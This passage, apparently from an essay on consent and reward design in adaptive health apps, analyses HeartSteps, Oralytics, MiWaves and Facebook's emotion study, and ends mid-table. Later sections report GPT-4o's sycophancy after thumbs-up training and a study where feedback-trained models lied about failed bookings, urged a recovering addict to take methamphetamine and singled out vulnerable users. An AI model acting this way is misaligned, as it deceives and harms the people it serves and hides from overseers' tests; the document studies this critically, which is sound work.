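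Participants should also know that responding to prompts brings more of them. One of Li and colleagues' participants felt "pressured to do something" because the coach would ask again. An algorithm like the one in HeartSteps would count a walk taken under that pressure as a success, because it measures only steps, and would send more of the prompts that led to it. People who understand this can correct the algorithm by ignoring prompts they resent or, better, by turning them off. If a system pools data, as Oralytics did, participants should also know that their responses will affect which prompts strangers receive.

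Chatbots make this kind of consent harder to obtain. Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, could only send or withhold messages that its designers had written beforehand. A coach built on a language model writes each reply as it goes, so nobody can list in advance what it might say. Its makers can describe the kinds of technique it may use and name some that it may not. That description is less complete than what Oralytics could offer, and it is only as reliable as the model is at following its instructions.

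### How much to disclose

Researchers can usually explain repeated randomization in full without spoiling the experiment, though they sometimes worry that they can't. Participants who know that chance decides whether a prompt comes tonight still do not know whether one will. Oralytics was an open-label trial, meaning that nobody concealed the treatment, and Shetty's registry entry describes all three techniques and the rule by which the algorithm adjusts. Few prospective participants read trial registries, however, so publishing the details there cannot replace telling them directly.

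The empathy study is a harder case because it concerned the technique itself. Many participants did not notice that the coach's empathy varied, and one said afterward that they "did not think that it was about empathy." Even so, Li and colleagues found that participants' intention to follow the coach's advice, and their confidence that they could, rose faster with the most empathetic version than with the least. They suggest that a warm tone can sway people who do not consciously notice it. The evidence is weak, because the study had 13 participants and found no significant difference in the average ratings. If they are right, it is doubtful that participants who agreed to the goal of walking more had also agreed to the means.

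The screening survey had asked people how empathetic they wanted the coach to be. Four of the 13 chose the most direct style and none chose the most empathetic, but the study gave all of them every version. This probably did little harm. Still, it is odd for researchers to know someone's preference about a technique and set it aside to learn whether the technique works anyway.

Weijer and colleagues cite international guidelines under which an ethics committee may waive or modify consent if the research has important social value, would not be feasible otherwise, and poses no more than minimal risk. A study of empathy could plausibly meet all three conditions, since people who know that the researchers are varying warmth will look for it. The researchers could also come closer to full consent by telling people that the coach's style will change from week to week, that they will explain the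 change at the end, and that anyone who prefers to know everything in advance should not join. Research ethicists call this authorized deception, because people knowingly agree to some concealment. A company testing which tone keeps customers subscribed would struggle to show important social value, but it could use authorized deception just as easily.

### Continuing and withdrawing

Consent can lapse without anyone withdrawing it, because people's circumstances change over a year and they learn what the messages are like only by receiving them. HeartSteps II staff revisited consent after enrollment. Participants returned a signed form and wore an activity tracker for a week with the app locked. A staff member then called them, went through the study procedures again and helped them choose the times for walking suggestions. The app store page for the University of Michigan's *MiWaves* describes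 a library where users can look back at the messages they were sent. Someone who finds twelve messages there about managing a bad mood can judge the program better than they could from a consent form.

The studies differ most in how they treated participants who stopped responding. Li and colleagues texted participants every 48 hours to invite them to the next session and remind them that they could leave the study at any time by not replying. In HeartSteps II, inactivity led to more contact. Participants whose tracker sent no data got an automatic text after 48 hours, another after 72 hours and a phone call after a week. Those who didn't open the app got a text after four days and a call after more than a week. Those who skipped morning surveys got reminders after three and five days and a call after seven.

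The researchers have decent reasons to call. A tracker that stops sending data may have a flat battery, and missing data can ruin a year's work. But a participant who has lost interest and does not want to explain this to a researcher will find it harder to leave HeartSteps than the empathy study. A text that offered both choices ("reply 1 for help with your tracker, 2 to stop") would help researchers recover missing data and let participants leave without a conversation.

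When someone leaves a study that uses a learning algorithm, the algorithm also has to stop treating them as a participant. Trella and colleagues list failure to register that a participant has left the trial among the faults that need immediate attention. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed several people who had enrolled fraudulently, but the algorithm was not updated. Its list of active participants no longer matched the real one, and one participant received the choice meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day. However, a shared model retains what it has learned from someone who leaves unless the team retrains it without their data. The consent form should say whether the team will do this.

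### Weak moments and dependent positions

Just-in-time interventions often target moments when people are least able to decide well, such as during a craving or a spell of stress. This is defensible when the person agreed to it in a calmer state. For example, a smoker can decide on Sunday that she wants a message when she has a craving on Friday night. If she agrees during that craving to something new, such as a stricter program or a paid upgrade, her consent is much weaker. A system should therefore let people reduce or stop its influence at any moment, but wait until they are calm before asking to extend it.

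Conversations can also turn to topics that nobody agreed to discuss. Li and colleagues' coach included exercises for stress relief, and a few participants began to discuss their mental health. One reported a panic attack. The researchers had restricted the coach's topics so that people would be less likely to rely on it for clinical support, but they report that this made users less engaged.

Dependence can weaken consent even when a person is calm. Li and colleagues recruited partly by emailing computer science students at their own university, and students may worry about disappointing people in their department. Young people may depend on parents from whom they are hiding the behavior they need help with. In *Developing an Adaptive Mobile Intervention to Address Risky Substance Use Among Adolescents*, researchers enrolled 16- and 17-year-olds without their parents' consent under a formal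 waiver, partly because many teenagers might otherwise have stayed away. Similarly, if an employer gives staff an AI assistant and sets it to encourage regular breaks, an employee may reasonably wonder who will hear about a refusal.

A person can come to feel dependent on the chatbot. One participant in the empathy study hesitated to criticize the stress exercises for fear "that the bot would be mad at me." Someone who feels this way may find it hard to tell the chatbot that they want to quit. Li and colleagues sent their reminders about leaving as ordinary text messages, outside the WhatsApp conversation. They did this because of a technical restriction on scheduled messages, but text messages were probably the better place for the reminders anyway.

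### Letting users set the goal

Letting people set their own goal is one way to get firmer consent to it, and HeartSteps II does this in part. Each week, it proposes a target of 20 minutes more moderate or vigorous activity than the participant did the week before, up to the 150 minutes that clinical guidelines recommend. During a weekly review, participants can lower the target or raise it, even above 150 minutes, and they report how confident they are of reaching it. But the walking-suggestion algorithm learns from the steps participants take in the half hour after each decision, regardless of the target they chose.

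Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, carry the user's goal into the algorithm. They observe that earlier systems maximized an outcome that researchers had chosen, such as step count, as though every participant wanted as many steps as possible. In their design, the reward for a given user is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ

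Each U is a score for how well one of the user's goals or preferences is met. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much each goal or preference matters. A goal might be 10,000 steps a day, and a preference might be few notifications, or none on weekdays.

A user might give steps a weight of 0.7 and peace and quiet a weight of 0.3. The algorithm might predict that a prompt would raise the score for steps from 0.5 to 0.6 and lower the score for quiet from 1 to 0.5. The weighted gain would be 0.07 and the weighted loss 0.15, so the algorithm wouldn't send the prompt. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain would be 0.09 and the loss 0.05, so the algorithm would send it.

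Tailoring an algorithm to individual goals would normally leave it with very little data per person. Mandyam and colleagues avoid this by pooling everyone's data to learn how a prompt affects step counts, then using each user's own scores to rate the predicted outcomes. Users can change their goals at any time without restarting the learning, because what the algorithm has learned about prompts remains true. The researchers proved that the total reward lost while learning grows at about the same rate as in the standard method, up to a constant that depends on how sharply the scores react to changes in the outcome. In two simulations, one based on a large study of gym attendance and a survey of people's preferences, the method did better than algorithms that ignored personal goals or learned about each user separately.

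Unlike simulated users, who state their goals exactly and never regret them, real users may not know how to weigh more steps against fewer interruptions. Many will keep whatever weights the designer suggests, in which case the designer has chosen their goal. For consent, it still seems right that the person decides what counts as success and the algorithm learns only how to achieve it.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

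For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through a social network. Adam Kramer, who worked at Facebook, published the results in 2014 with the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. The software left out some of the friends' posts that contained positive words for one group of users, and some that contained negative words for another. Each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user, and control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

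People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect was only about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. According to the paper, even this could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale.

"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" stated that the study was consistent with Facebook's data use policy and that users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they opened their accounts. Many readers disagreed. *Forbes* reported that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where coauthor Jeffrey Hancock worked, had concluded that its review board did not need to approve the project because Facebook had run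 the experiment for its own purposes. The journal then published an expression of concern that the data collection might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Adam Kramer, the lead author, apologized for how the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it had caused.

Defenders of the study pointed out that Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, so there was no neutral feed for the experiment to disturb. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer argued that a review board could properly have approved it without full consent because the risk was so low. The first defense is weak because Facebook's everyday practice also lacked specific consent. Meyer's is stronger, but the conditions that Weijer and colleagues cite require that the research be infeasible otherwise. Facebook could have invited users to join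 occasional studies of the feed, chosen its sample from those who agreed, and told them afterward what it had done.

The Facebook study probably affected behavior less than Oralytics did. But Facebook users had not opened accounts to have their moods changed for research, and they had no chance to agree to the goal, the technique or the randomization.

### What an assistant's users have authorized

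The terms of service for a general AI assistant resemble Facebook's policy more than a trial's consent form. Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating the ethics of remote research data collection*, note that very few people read such terms, and that researchers should not treat acceptance as proof that users understand a study's risks. They add that people may have accepted a common platform's terms long before a study used it for more sensitive purposes. Accepting the terms may satisfy a legal rule, which a later section discusses. It authorizes what a user would expect the service to require, such as processing their questions, but it cannot authorize a goal that the terms do not name.

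Turning on an assistant's memory gives it permission to remember information. A user may do this to avoid mentioning a peanut allergy every time they ask for a recipe. If the assistant then uses months of recipes to steer them toward eating less, it is treating consent to data storage as consent to influence. Users also need to be able to correct what an assistant remembers. A participant in the empathy study told the coach that an ankle injury had healed, but the coach kept treating it as an obstacle. The same error would be worse if the user had said they no longer wanted to lose weight.

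A user who explicitly asks an assistant to "help me stop looking at my phone in bed" invites the ordinary ways of helping, such as suggestions, a plan and perhaps a reminder if the assistant can send one. The request does not cover guilt or flattery. It also does not cover an experiment in which the company randomly chooses who gets the reminder, or the use of this person's bedtime failures to train a system that will persuade other people. The company would need to ask separately for consent to each, and the user could refuse without losing the help.

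Whether agreement to one goal extends to another depends on whether the second is a means to the first. An assistant helping someone sleep may mention their late coffee, because cutting it out could help. It might also encourage weight loss, because heavier people tend to sleep worse, but people have strong and private views about weight, and most would be surprised to have it raised when they asked for help with sleep. If the user would be likely to ask "why are you bringing that up?", the assistant should ask before it continues. The assistant also should not assume that a user who wanted help with sleep during exam season still wants it the following year.

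### When people click through

Frequent consent requests may defeat their own purpose, because people who see a consent screen every day learn to dismiss it. The company then has a record of users agreeing to everything, but they haven't meaningfully authorized any of it. In medicine, Weijer and colleagues describe a similar concern behind a proposal to give patients less information at the start of a trial, since too much causes anxiety and confusion. They answer that reducing anxiety this way may also reduce patients' autonomy, but this doesn't solve the practical problem of information overload.

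Shorter and better-timed consent requests help somewhat. The protocol *Delivering vaping cessation interventions to adolescents and young adults on Instagram* acknowledges that people on phones may skip a standard consent form. Its researchers therefore made a short version and a video, and kept the full text available on the study website. Unlike a form, an assistant can also ask in the conversation where the matter comes up. "Do you want me to check in about this next week?" is quick to answer and concerns something the user is already thinking about.

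Most of the burden of asking for consent disappears if the company asks only when the influence changes. A user who has agreed to a weekly check-in about sleep does not need to approve each one. The company should ask again when there is a new goal, a new kind of technique or a new experiment, or when the user has ignored the help for a long time. The default when a user doesn't answer matters more than how often the company asks. If a HeartSteps participant skips the weekly review, the app sets the next target by its usual formula, which keeps an agreed program running. If an assistant proposes something new and the user doesn't answer, it should leave the new feature off. If it has asked twice whether the check-ins are still welcome and received no answer, it should stop sending them.

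## Choosing the outcome that the system is trained to raise

A user may agree to weekly check-ins because they want to sleep better, but developers cannot train a learning algorithm on that goal directly. They have to choose a number that the algorithm can compute soon after each message. If they choose the length of the user's replies, the algorithm may learn to send check-ins late at night, when the user is chatty, which would work against the user's goal of sleeping better.

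### Why trials reward a near-term behavior

Gum disease develops over years, but Oralytics participants used the app for only 70 days. A dental exam on the last day would have given one result per participant for 140 decisions about prompts, so it could not have shown which prompts helped. It would also have come too late to change that participant's prompts. Brushing scores come in twice a day, so the algorithm can use this week's scores to choose next week's prompts.

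The near-term behavior is rarely the outcome people care about most. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, point out that substance use at six months often matters more than substance use the next day. They developed a method that uses data from a micro-randomized trial to estimate which prompting rule would have led to the best long-term outcome. Roughly, the method gives more weight to participants whose randomly assigned prompts matched the rule being evaluated.

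These weights become unstable when there are many decision points. Suppose a trial sent prompts half the time and researchers want to evaluate a rule that sends them 80% of the time. Each prompt sent multiplies a participant's weight by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each prompt withheld multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After 50 decisions, someone who happened to get 30 prompts counts about a thousand times as much as someone who got 25. Wolf and colleagues stabilize the estimate by keeping the rule close to the trial's own probabilities at the early decision points. But their method needs the final outcomes, so an algorithm that has to choose prompts before then still needs to learn from an outcome that can be measured sooner.

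### What makes a proximal outcome defensible

A proximal outcome is a reasonable stand-in for the distal outcome if it meets four conditions. Raising it should improve the distal outcome. The system should be able to measure it reliably. The algorithm should receive no reward for raising it past the point where doing so helps. Finally, the person should regard a higher score as a success.

Researchers often assume the causal condition holds without testing it. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) writes that researchers currently rely on behavioral theory to justify assuming that long-term effects exist, and proposes a way to test for them. The method compares the long-term outcome when the app sends a prompt at one decision point with the outcome when it does not, while every other decision is randomized as in the trial. In data from the first HeartSteps trial, Qian detected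 no average effect of a walking suggestion on daily steps in the final week, though with 37 participants the trial could easily have missed one.

Sometimes the best outcome can't be used because it is too hard to measure. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. Phone sensors can't detect whether someone chose a low-salt food. The team decided against asking participants each time because that would annoy them, would leave many gaps in the data and might not reflect what they really ate. Instead, the algorithm receives a reward if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a grocery store or restaurant, where they might use it to look up low-salt options.

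*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hospital example of overshooting, in which a system rewarded for shorter stays may favor sending patients home too early. Zhao also recommends that developers document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, which is relevant to the fourth condition. A hospital manager and a patient may both want a short stay, but the patient wants to go home only after getting better.

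### Brushing quality in Oralytics

For Oralytics, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined the quality of a brushing session as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

B is the number of seconds the person brushed, P is the number of seconds in which they pressed too hard, and "min" means the smaller of the two values.

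| Seconds brushed | Seconds of excess pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 130 |
| 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 240 | 0 | 180 |
| 240 | 60 | 180 |

Only the first three minutes of brushing count, one minute more than dentists recommend. The team added this cap so that the algorithm would not learn to encourage over-brushing. Few people get near the cap, so it may seem like a technicality. In an earlier pilot with 13 people and the same sensors, the average brushing time was 78 seconds, and in 48% of sessions the person did not brush at all.

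But the cap also affects who gets prompts. Suppose that a prompt would lead Ana, who usually brushes for 60 seconds, to brush for 90, and would lead Ben, who usually brushes for 180, to brush for 240. Without a cap, prompting Ben is worth 60 points and prompting Ana is worth 30, so the algorithm would learn to favor people like Ben. With the cap, prompting Ben is worth nothing. The designers have in effect made an ethical judgment that Ben brushes enough, and that the app should not bother him just because prompts would make him brush longer.

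The last row of the table shows a small flaw. Because the cap applies after the subtraction, someone who brushes for four minutes and presses too hard for one of them still gets full marks. Capping the brushing time first would give that session a score of 120.

A more important omission is how evenly a person brushes the four quarters of the mouth. The toothbrush can record this only when it has a Bluetooth connection and the person stands close enough to the docking station. The pilot collected this information for about 82% of sessions, and the team left it out of the score as too unreliable. As a result, someone who spends three minutes on their front teeth can score 180, although the trial's registry entry lists wider coverage of the mouth among its aims. Leaving it out still seems right, since otherwise a person's score would depend partly on where they stood in the bathroom.

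The team also had to decide whose brushing mattered. In simulations, they compared versions of the algorithm by the total brushing quality of the average user and of the user at the 25th percentile, so a version that helped only good brushers would have looked worse. The algorithm's final reward was Q minus a penalty for sending too many prompts.

Brushing quality meets the four conditions fairly well. Regular brushing prevents a good deal of dental disease, the toothbrush measures most of what matters, the cap limits overshooting, and people who join a brushing program presumably want to brush better.

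### Engagement in MiWaves

Ghosh and colleagues scored engagement in MiWaves on four levels.

| Reward | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Did not open the app or complete the check-in |
| 1 | Browsed the app for more than 10 seconds but did not complete the check-in |
| 2 | Completed the check-in and reported not having thought about or used any idea from the messages |
| 3 | Completed the check-in and reported having thought about or used one |

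This scale does not include cannabis use. Reported use helps determine whether the algorithm sends a message, but reducing use does not raise the algorithm's reward. The reward can be 3 each time for a participant who smokes all day and completes both check-ins, and it is 0 for one who quits in the first week and forgets about the app.

The assumption that engagement lowers cannabis use is plausible, because messages can help only those who read them, and twice-daily reporting may make people notice how much they use. In *reBandit*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) give another reason for rewarding engagement: researchers need it to assess the intervention after the study ends. That is fair in a 30-day pilot, but it serves the researchers more than the participants, who presumably did not join to complete more check-ins.

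Comparing engaged participants with unengaged ones does not establish whether engagement improves outcomes, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Correlates of Engagement and Associations With Outcomes* (Mahroug, Lachance-Touchette and colleagues, 2026) studied an app for young people with psychosis who wanted to change how they used cannabis. The people who completed five or six of its six modules started with more education and more social support, either of which might help someone cut down. Even so, no number of completed modules was significantly associated with better cannabis outcomes. With only 46 people in the app group, this is weak evidence against the assumption that engagement improves outcomes.

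A better test would randomly give some people a feature meant to raise engagement and then measure everyone's cannabis use. Baumgartner, Schaub and colleagues (2021) used this kind of design in *CANreduce 2.0 Adherence-Focused Guidance for Internet Self-Help Among Cannabis Users*. They randomly assigned 575 cannabis users to an online program with a personal coach who appeared in pictures and videos, the same program with an anonymous support team, or a waiting list. After three months, people with the personal coach had cut their use by 8.2 days a month and people with the anonymous team by 9.8 days. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 21% of participants completed the final assessment. If such a feature clearly raised engagement without changing cannabis use, that would be evidence against the MiWaves assumption.

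The MiWaves data allow a more direct check, since the timing of each message was partly random and participants reported their cannabis use at the next check-in. If messages raised engagement but did not lower reported use, the assumption would look doubtful, at least over a few hours. But people report their use only when they complete a check-in, so the data are missing for the people who engage least.

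A proxy can also work at first and then stop working. Gonzalez and colleagues expect this to happen in LowSalt4Life 2. By the final month, someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need to open the app, and the algorithm will count this as a failure. The team expected that the algorithm might then send too few messages, and accepted this because people tire of notifications anyway. A company that earns money from use of its app might instead try to get the person to open it again. As a safeguard, LowSalt4Life 2 also measures whether people with adaptive notifications eat less salt than people with the app alone.

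*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) describes a way to keep engagement in the reward without assuming that it is valuable. The researchers use data to estimate how well the proximal outcome and engagement predict the reward they ultimately care about, then train the algorithm on that prediction. Engagement therefore adds almost nothing to the training reward if it doesn't help predict the ultimate one. But engagement can predict the ultimate reward well without causing it.

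### The heart drugs that corrected the wrong thing

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the result a patient cares about. The best-known warning about surrogate outcomes comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats with drugs saved lives, but the treatment seemed sensible because of this link.

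*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. Before the comparison began, doctors tried the trial's drugs on 2,309 patients and continued with only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. By the surrogate measure, treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the comparison. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

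The extra heartbeats were a warning sign, but the drugs that removed them raised the risk of death in some other way. Similarly, people who engage with a cannabis app may use less cannabis even if pushing them to engage makes no difference. Pushing them might even increase their use, if a message reminds someone of cannabis and sets off a craving. The stakes are far lower than in CAST, but the error would be harder to catch because MiWaves gave the app to everyone, whereas CAST had a placebo group and counted deaths.

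### Approval as a reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

Developers of general AI assistants often have people rate or compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic. In two posts over the following days, the company reported that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

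OpenAI explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Before the release, the model had done well in standard evaluations, and most users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the favorable results. It later called this the wrong decision.

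A click on the thumbs-up button is easy to record and reflects something the user values at that moment. But its causal link to being helped is weak, because bad advice can be pleasant to read. It also has no limit like the 180-second cap, so the model can keep gaining from more praise. The user test measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded, so it could not expose the problem, just as heart rhythms could not show whether the heart drugs were safe.

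Some users want affirmation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analyzed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and left them spiraling. Others, dealing with trauma or isolation, sought reassurance, and the researchers concluded that eliminating sycophancy entirely might be a mistake. People who post about the subject are not typical users, so the study cannot show how common either view is. But it does suggest why approval is a poor training target. Someone who wants comfort after a death and someone who wants a business plan checked may both click thumbs-up on a warm answer, even if the plan is bad.

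### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied what a model learns when developers train it directly on user feedback. In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" (2024), they used language models to simulate users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. The model in training, usually a small version of Meta's Llama 3, talked with these simulated users, who gave feedback. The researchers then trained it toward the conversations with the best feedback and away from those with the worst, and repeated the process.

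The model reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. The booking assistant learned to tell people their booking had gone through when it had failed. In a therapy conversation, a trained model advised a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week.

Even when the researchers reduced the share of vulnerable users, who would reward this behavior, to only 2%, the model learned to recognize them from what they said and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who looked at average behavior, or tested the model only on typical users, would probably see nothing wrong. The researchers also tried ordinary safety training and having another model filter out bad conversations before training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation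 subtler.

The experiments cannot show how often real people would reward such behavior, because the researchers wrote the vulnerabilities into the simulated users. But the experiments do show that training can produce manipulation that nobody intended. A badly chosen reward is also more dangerous in an assistant than in Oralytics, whose algorithm could not write its own messages.

### What developers say they optimize now

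In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left ChatGPT having done what they came to do. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure for a business, but an ambiguous measure of benefit to the user. A person may come back every day because the assistant is good at fixing spreadsheets, or because they no longer feel able to decide what to eat without it.

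Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses this ambiguity. It says that Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The constitution's example is a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

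This comes close to the condition that the user should share the value being optimized. But a person or another model still has to score particular answers against the description of good behavior to produce a reward, and neither company explains in these documents how much weight it gives each training signal. Zhao warns that using language models to turn stated goals into rewards does not remove the value judgments involved. Developers should be able to trace each part of the reward back to what the people affected said they wanted, and forward to what the system then does.

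### Whether an assistant can have a proximal outcome

A proximal outcome makes sense only in relation to a distal one, and a general AI assistant has no single distal outcome. The same person may use it to debug code, complain about a sister and plan a diet, and no one behavior would mean success in all three. A company that wants a single measure for every conversation will tend to choose whether users approve, how long they stay or whether they come back, because these apply to all conversations. These measures also suit the company. If it trains the assistant to raise the rate at which people return, it is deliberately influencing their habits, even if nobody there thinks of the product as a behavior-change program.

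The company could instead judge each task by its own standard, which for code might be whether the program passes its tests. This measures the quality of the help and not the user's behavior. Once the program works, a longer conversation doesn't raise the score. But most conversations have no such test, and finishing the task may not be what the user needs. For example, a student who asks for an essay and gets one has completed the task without learning to write.

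When a user states a behavioral goal, the assistant can be trained to raise a proximal outcome for that goal. For someone who wants to stop looking at their phone in bed, this could be the number of nights without the phone. The score should govern only that program, not how the assistant answers unrelated questions. Because the assistant would usually learn the result from the user, rewarding it for each reported good night may teach it to make bad nights embarrassing to admit, much as the booking assistant learned to hide its failures. The phone's record of screen time would be a safer measure, provided the user agrees to share it.

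For everything else, the company should probably not try to raise any particular behavior, and should limit the influence its assistant has anyway. In health care, Zhao advises against writing firm limits into the reward as large penalties, because an algorithm can trade a penalty for other gains. The same applies to an assistant. If the reward subtracts 5 points for guilt-tripping a departing user and adds 6 for another half hour of conversation, the algorithm will learn to guilt-trip.

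## Limits on how often and how strongly a system may intervene

An algorithm that is penalized for an intervention can still use it when other gains outweigh the penalty. Allowing this seems unacceptable for guilt-tripping but less clearly wrong for ordinary reminders. Reminding people once to brush their teeth does almost no harm, and a third reminder in the same day might still help someone. Designers therefore have to decide how many reminders are too many, and whether the algorithm may ever send more.

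### Burden, habituation, availability and receptivity

Burden is the attention and effort an intervention requires of a person, and the interruption or annoyance it causes. Habituation is mainly a problem for the program. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2022) note in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that people may eventually stop noticing notifications.

Frequent prompts can cause both burden and habituation, so researchers tend to discuss them together, but either can occur alone. Suppose Rosa still notices every reminder to brush and resents it, but obeys because ignoring it makes her feel guilty. The reminders burden her heavily even though she has not habituated. Omar has habituated completely. He stopped noticing the same reminders weeks ago, and they hardly burden him. An algorithm that learns only from whether people brush would keep prompting Rosa and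 stop prompting Omar.

Two other terms, availability and receptivity, describe a person's state at a given moment rather than the accumulated effect of interventions. A person is available if it is safe, ethical and practical to intervene now, and receptive if they are able and willing to take in the support. Someone who is driving is unavailable, while someone in a tense meeting may be available under the app's rules but is unlikely to be receptive. Designers can usually set a fixed rule for availability, but they have to estimate receptivity from clues such as the time of day or how the person responded to earlier prompts.

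Qian and colleagues recommend pushing only as much content as the desired effect requires, and dropping any component that changes behavior too little to justify the effort it demands. By this standard, a prompt that works may still be unacceptable if its benefit is too small. Applying the standard therefore requires someone to judge, for example, how many extra seconds of toothbrushing justify an interruption.

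### Schedules, hard limits and penalties

The simplest way to limit burden is to fix the schedule in advance, as the first HeartSteps trial did with five decision points a day. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *A Micro Randomized Trial of HeartSteps*, gives the chance of a suggestion at each available time as 60%, higher than the 40% in the 2015 design. According to *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), the app chose at random between suggesting a walk and suggesting a break from sitting. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) gives a probability of 30%, which fits the walking suggestions alone. Participants could therefore expect, on average, at most 1.5 walking suggestions a day and three suggestions of any kind.

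These figures are averages, and the schedule allowed days with more suggestions. Someone who was always available would get a suggestion at all five times on about 8% of days (0.6⁵), or roughly three days in the six-week trial.

The burden on participants depends on how often the system draws, as well as on the probability of a notification at each draw. During the first two months of the LowSalt4Life 2 trial, the app sent a notification with 80% probability, but only when a participant arrived at a grocery store or restaurant. Gonzalez and colleagues expected two to four such visits a week, which works out at about two or three notifications a week, compared with as many as 21 in HeartSteps.

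A hard limit applies whatever the algorithm predicts. For example, the HeartSteps app could not send a suggestion if sensors indicated that a participant might be driving. A cap of two messages a day would also be a hard limit. People can understand such limits and check whether the app follows them. The drawback is that hard limits treat everyone alike, including people who would have welcomed a third message.

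A penalty is more flexible because it raises the expected benefit a prompt must have before the algorithm will send it. Liao and colleagues built one for a later, 90-day version of HeartSteps for people with raised blood pressure. They had strong evidence from the first trial that suggestions became less effective the longer people took part. They also found that suggestions seemed to work less well after a period of frequent messages, and they warn that an algorithm that optimizes only for immediate results may send too many.

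Their algorithm keeps a running total of recent suggestions, which they call the dose. Before each decision, it multiplies the old total by 0.95 and adds 1 if the person has received any suggestion since the last decision. With five decisions a day, a suggestion's contribution halves in a little under three days. The algorithm then estimates how much another suggestion would reduce later activity at the current dose. It sends one with a probability equal to the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds this loss.

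### The Oralytics penalty

Oralytics uses a cruder penalty, which experts set in advance. In their 2022 paper on the design of the reward, Trella and colleagues define it as

R = Q − C

where Q is the brushing quality score, in seconds, and C is the cost of sending a prompt. Not sending one costs nothing. If the algorithm does send a prompt, then

C = ξ₁ (if recent brushing > 111 and dose > 0.5) + ξ₂ (if dose > 0.8)

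After simulations, the team planned to set both penalty sizes, ξ₁ and ξ₂, at 100 but said it would reconsider as more data came in. The threshold of 111 seconds was the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people, with sessions longer than two minutes counted as two minutes. The scientific team chose the thresholds 0.5 and 0.8 to represent, roughly, prompts in half and four-fifths of recent slots. Good brushers have the 0.5 threshold because the team believed these users would become annoyed sooner.

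The effect on decisions follows from subtraction. The reward with a prompt is the brushing score with a prompt minus C, and the reward without one is just the brushing score. Prompting is therefore worthwhile only if

expected brushing with a prompt − expected brushing without one > C

With no penalty, any improvement justifies a prompt. With a penalty of 100, the prompt has to add more than 100 seconds.

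The dose is a weighted average over the last 14 slots, or one week, in which a slot counts as 1 if the person got a prompt and 0 if not. Each slot has 13/14 of the weight of the one after it, so the most recent slot has about 11% of the total weight and the oldest has about 4%.

Suppose that a participant has received a prompt in every second slot, for example every morning and never in the evening. If the latest slot had a prompt, the used slots have weights in the proportion 1, (13/14)², (13/14)⁴ and so on, while the unused ones have 13/14 times as much. The dose is then

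1 / (1 + 13/14) = 14/27 ≈ 0.52

If the latest slot had no prompt, the prompts were in the slots with the smaller weights, and the dose is 13/27, or about 0.48. The planned penalties would have the following effects.

| Prompts over the past week | Dose | Cost of prompting a good brusher now | Cost of prompting anyone else now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second slot, but not the latest | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
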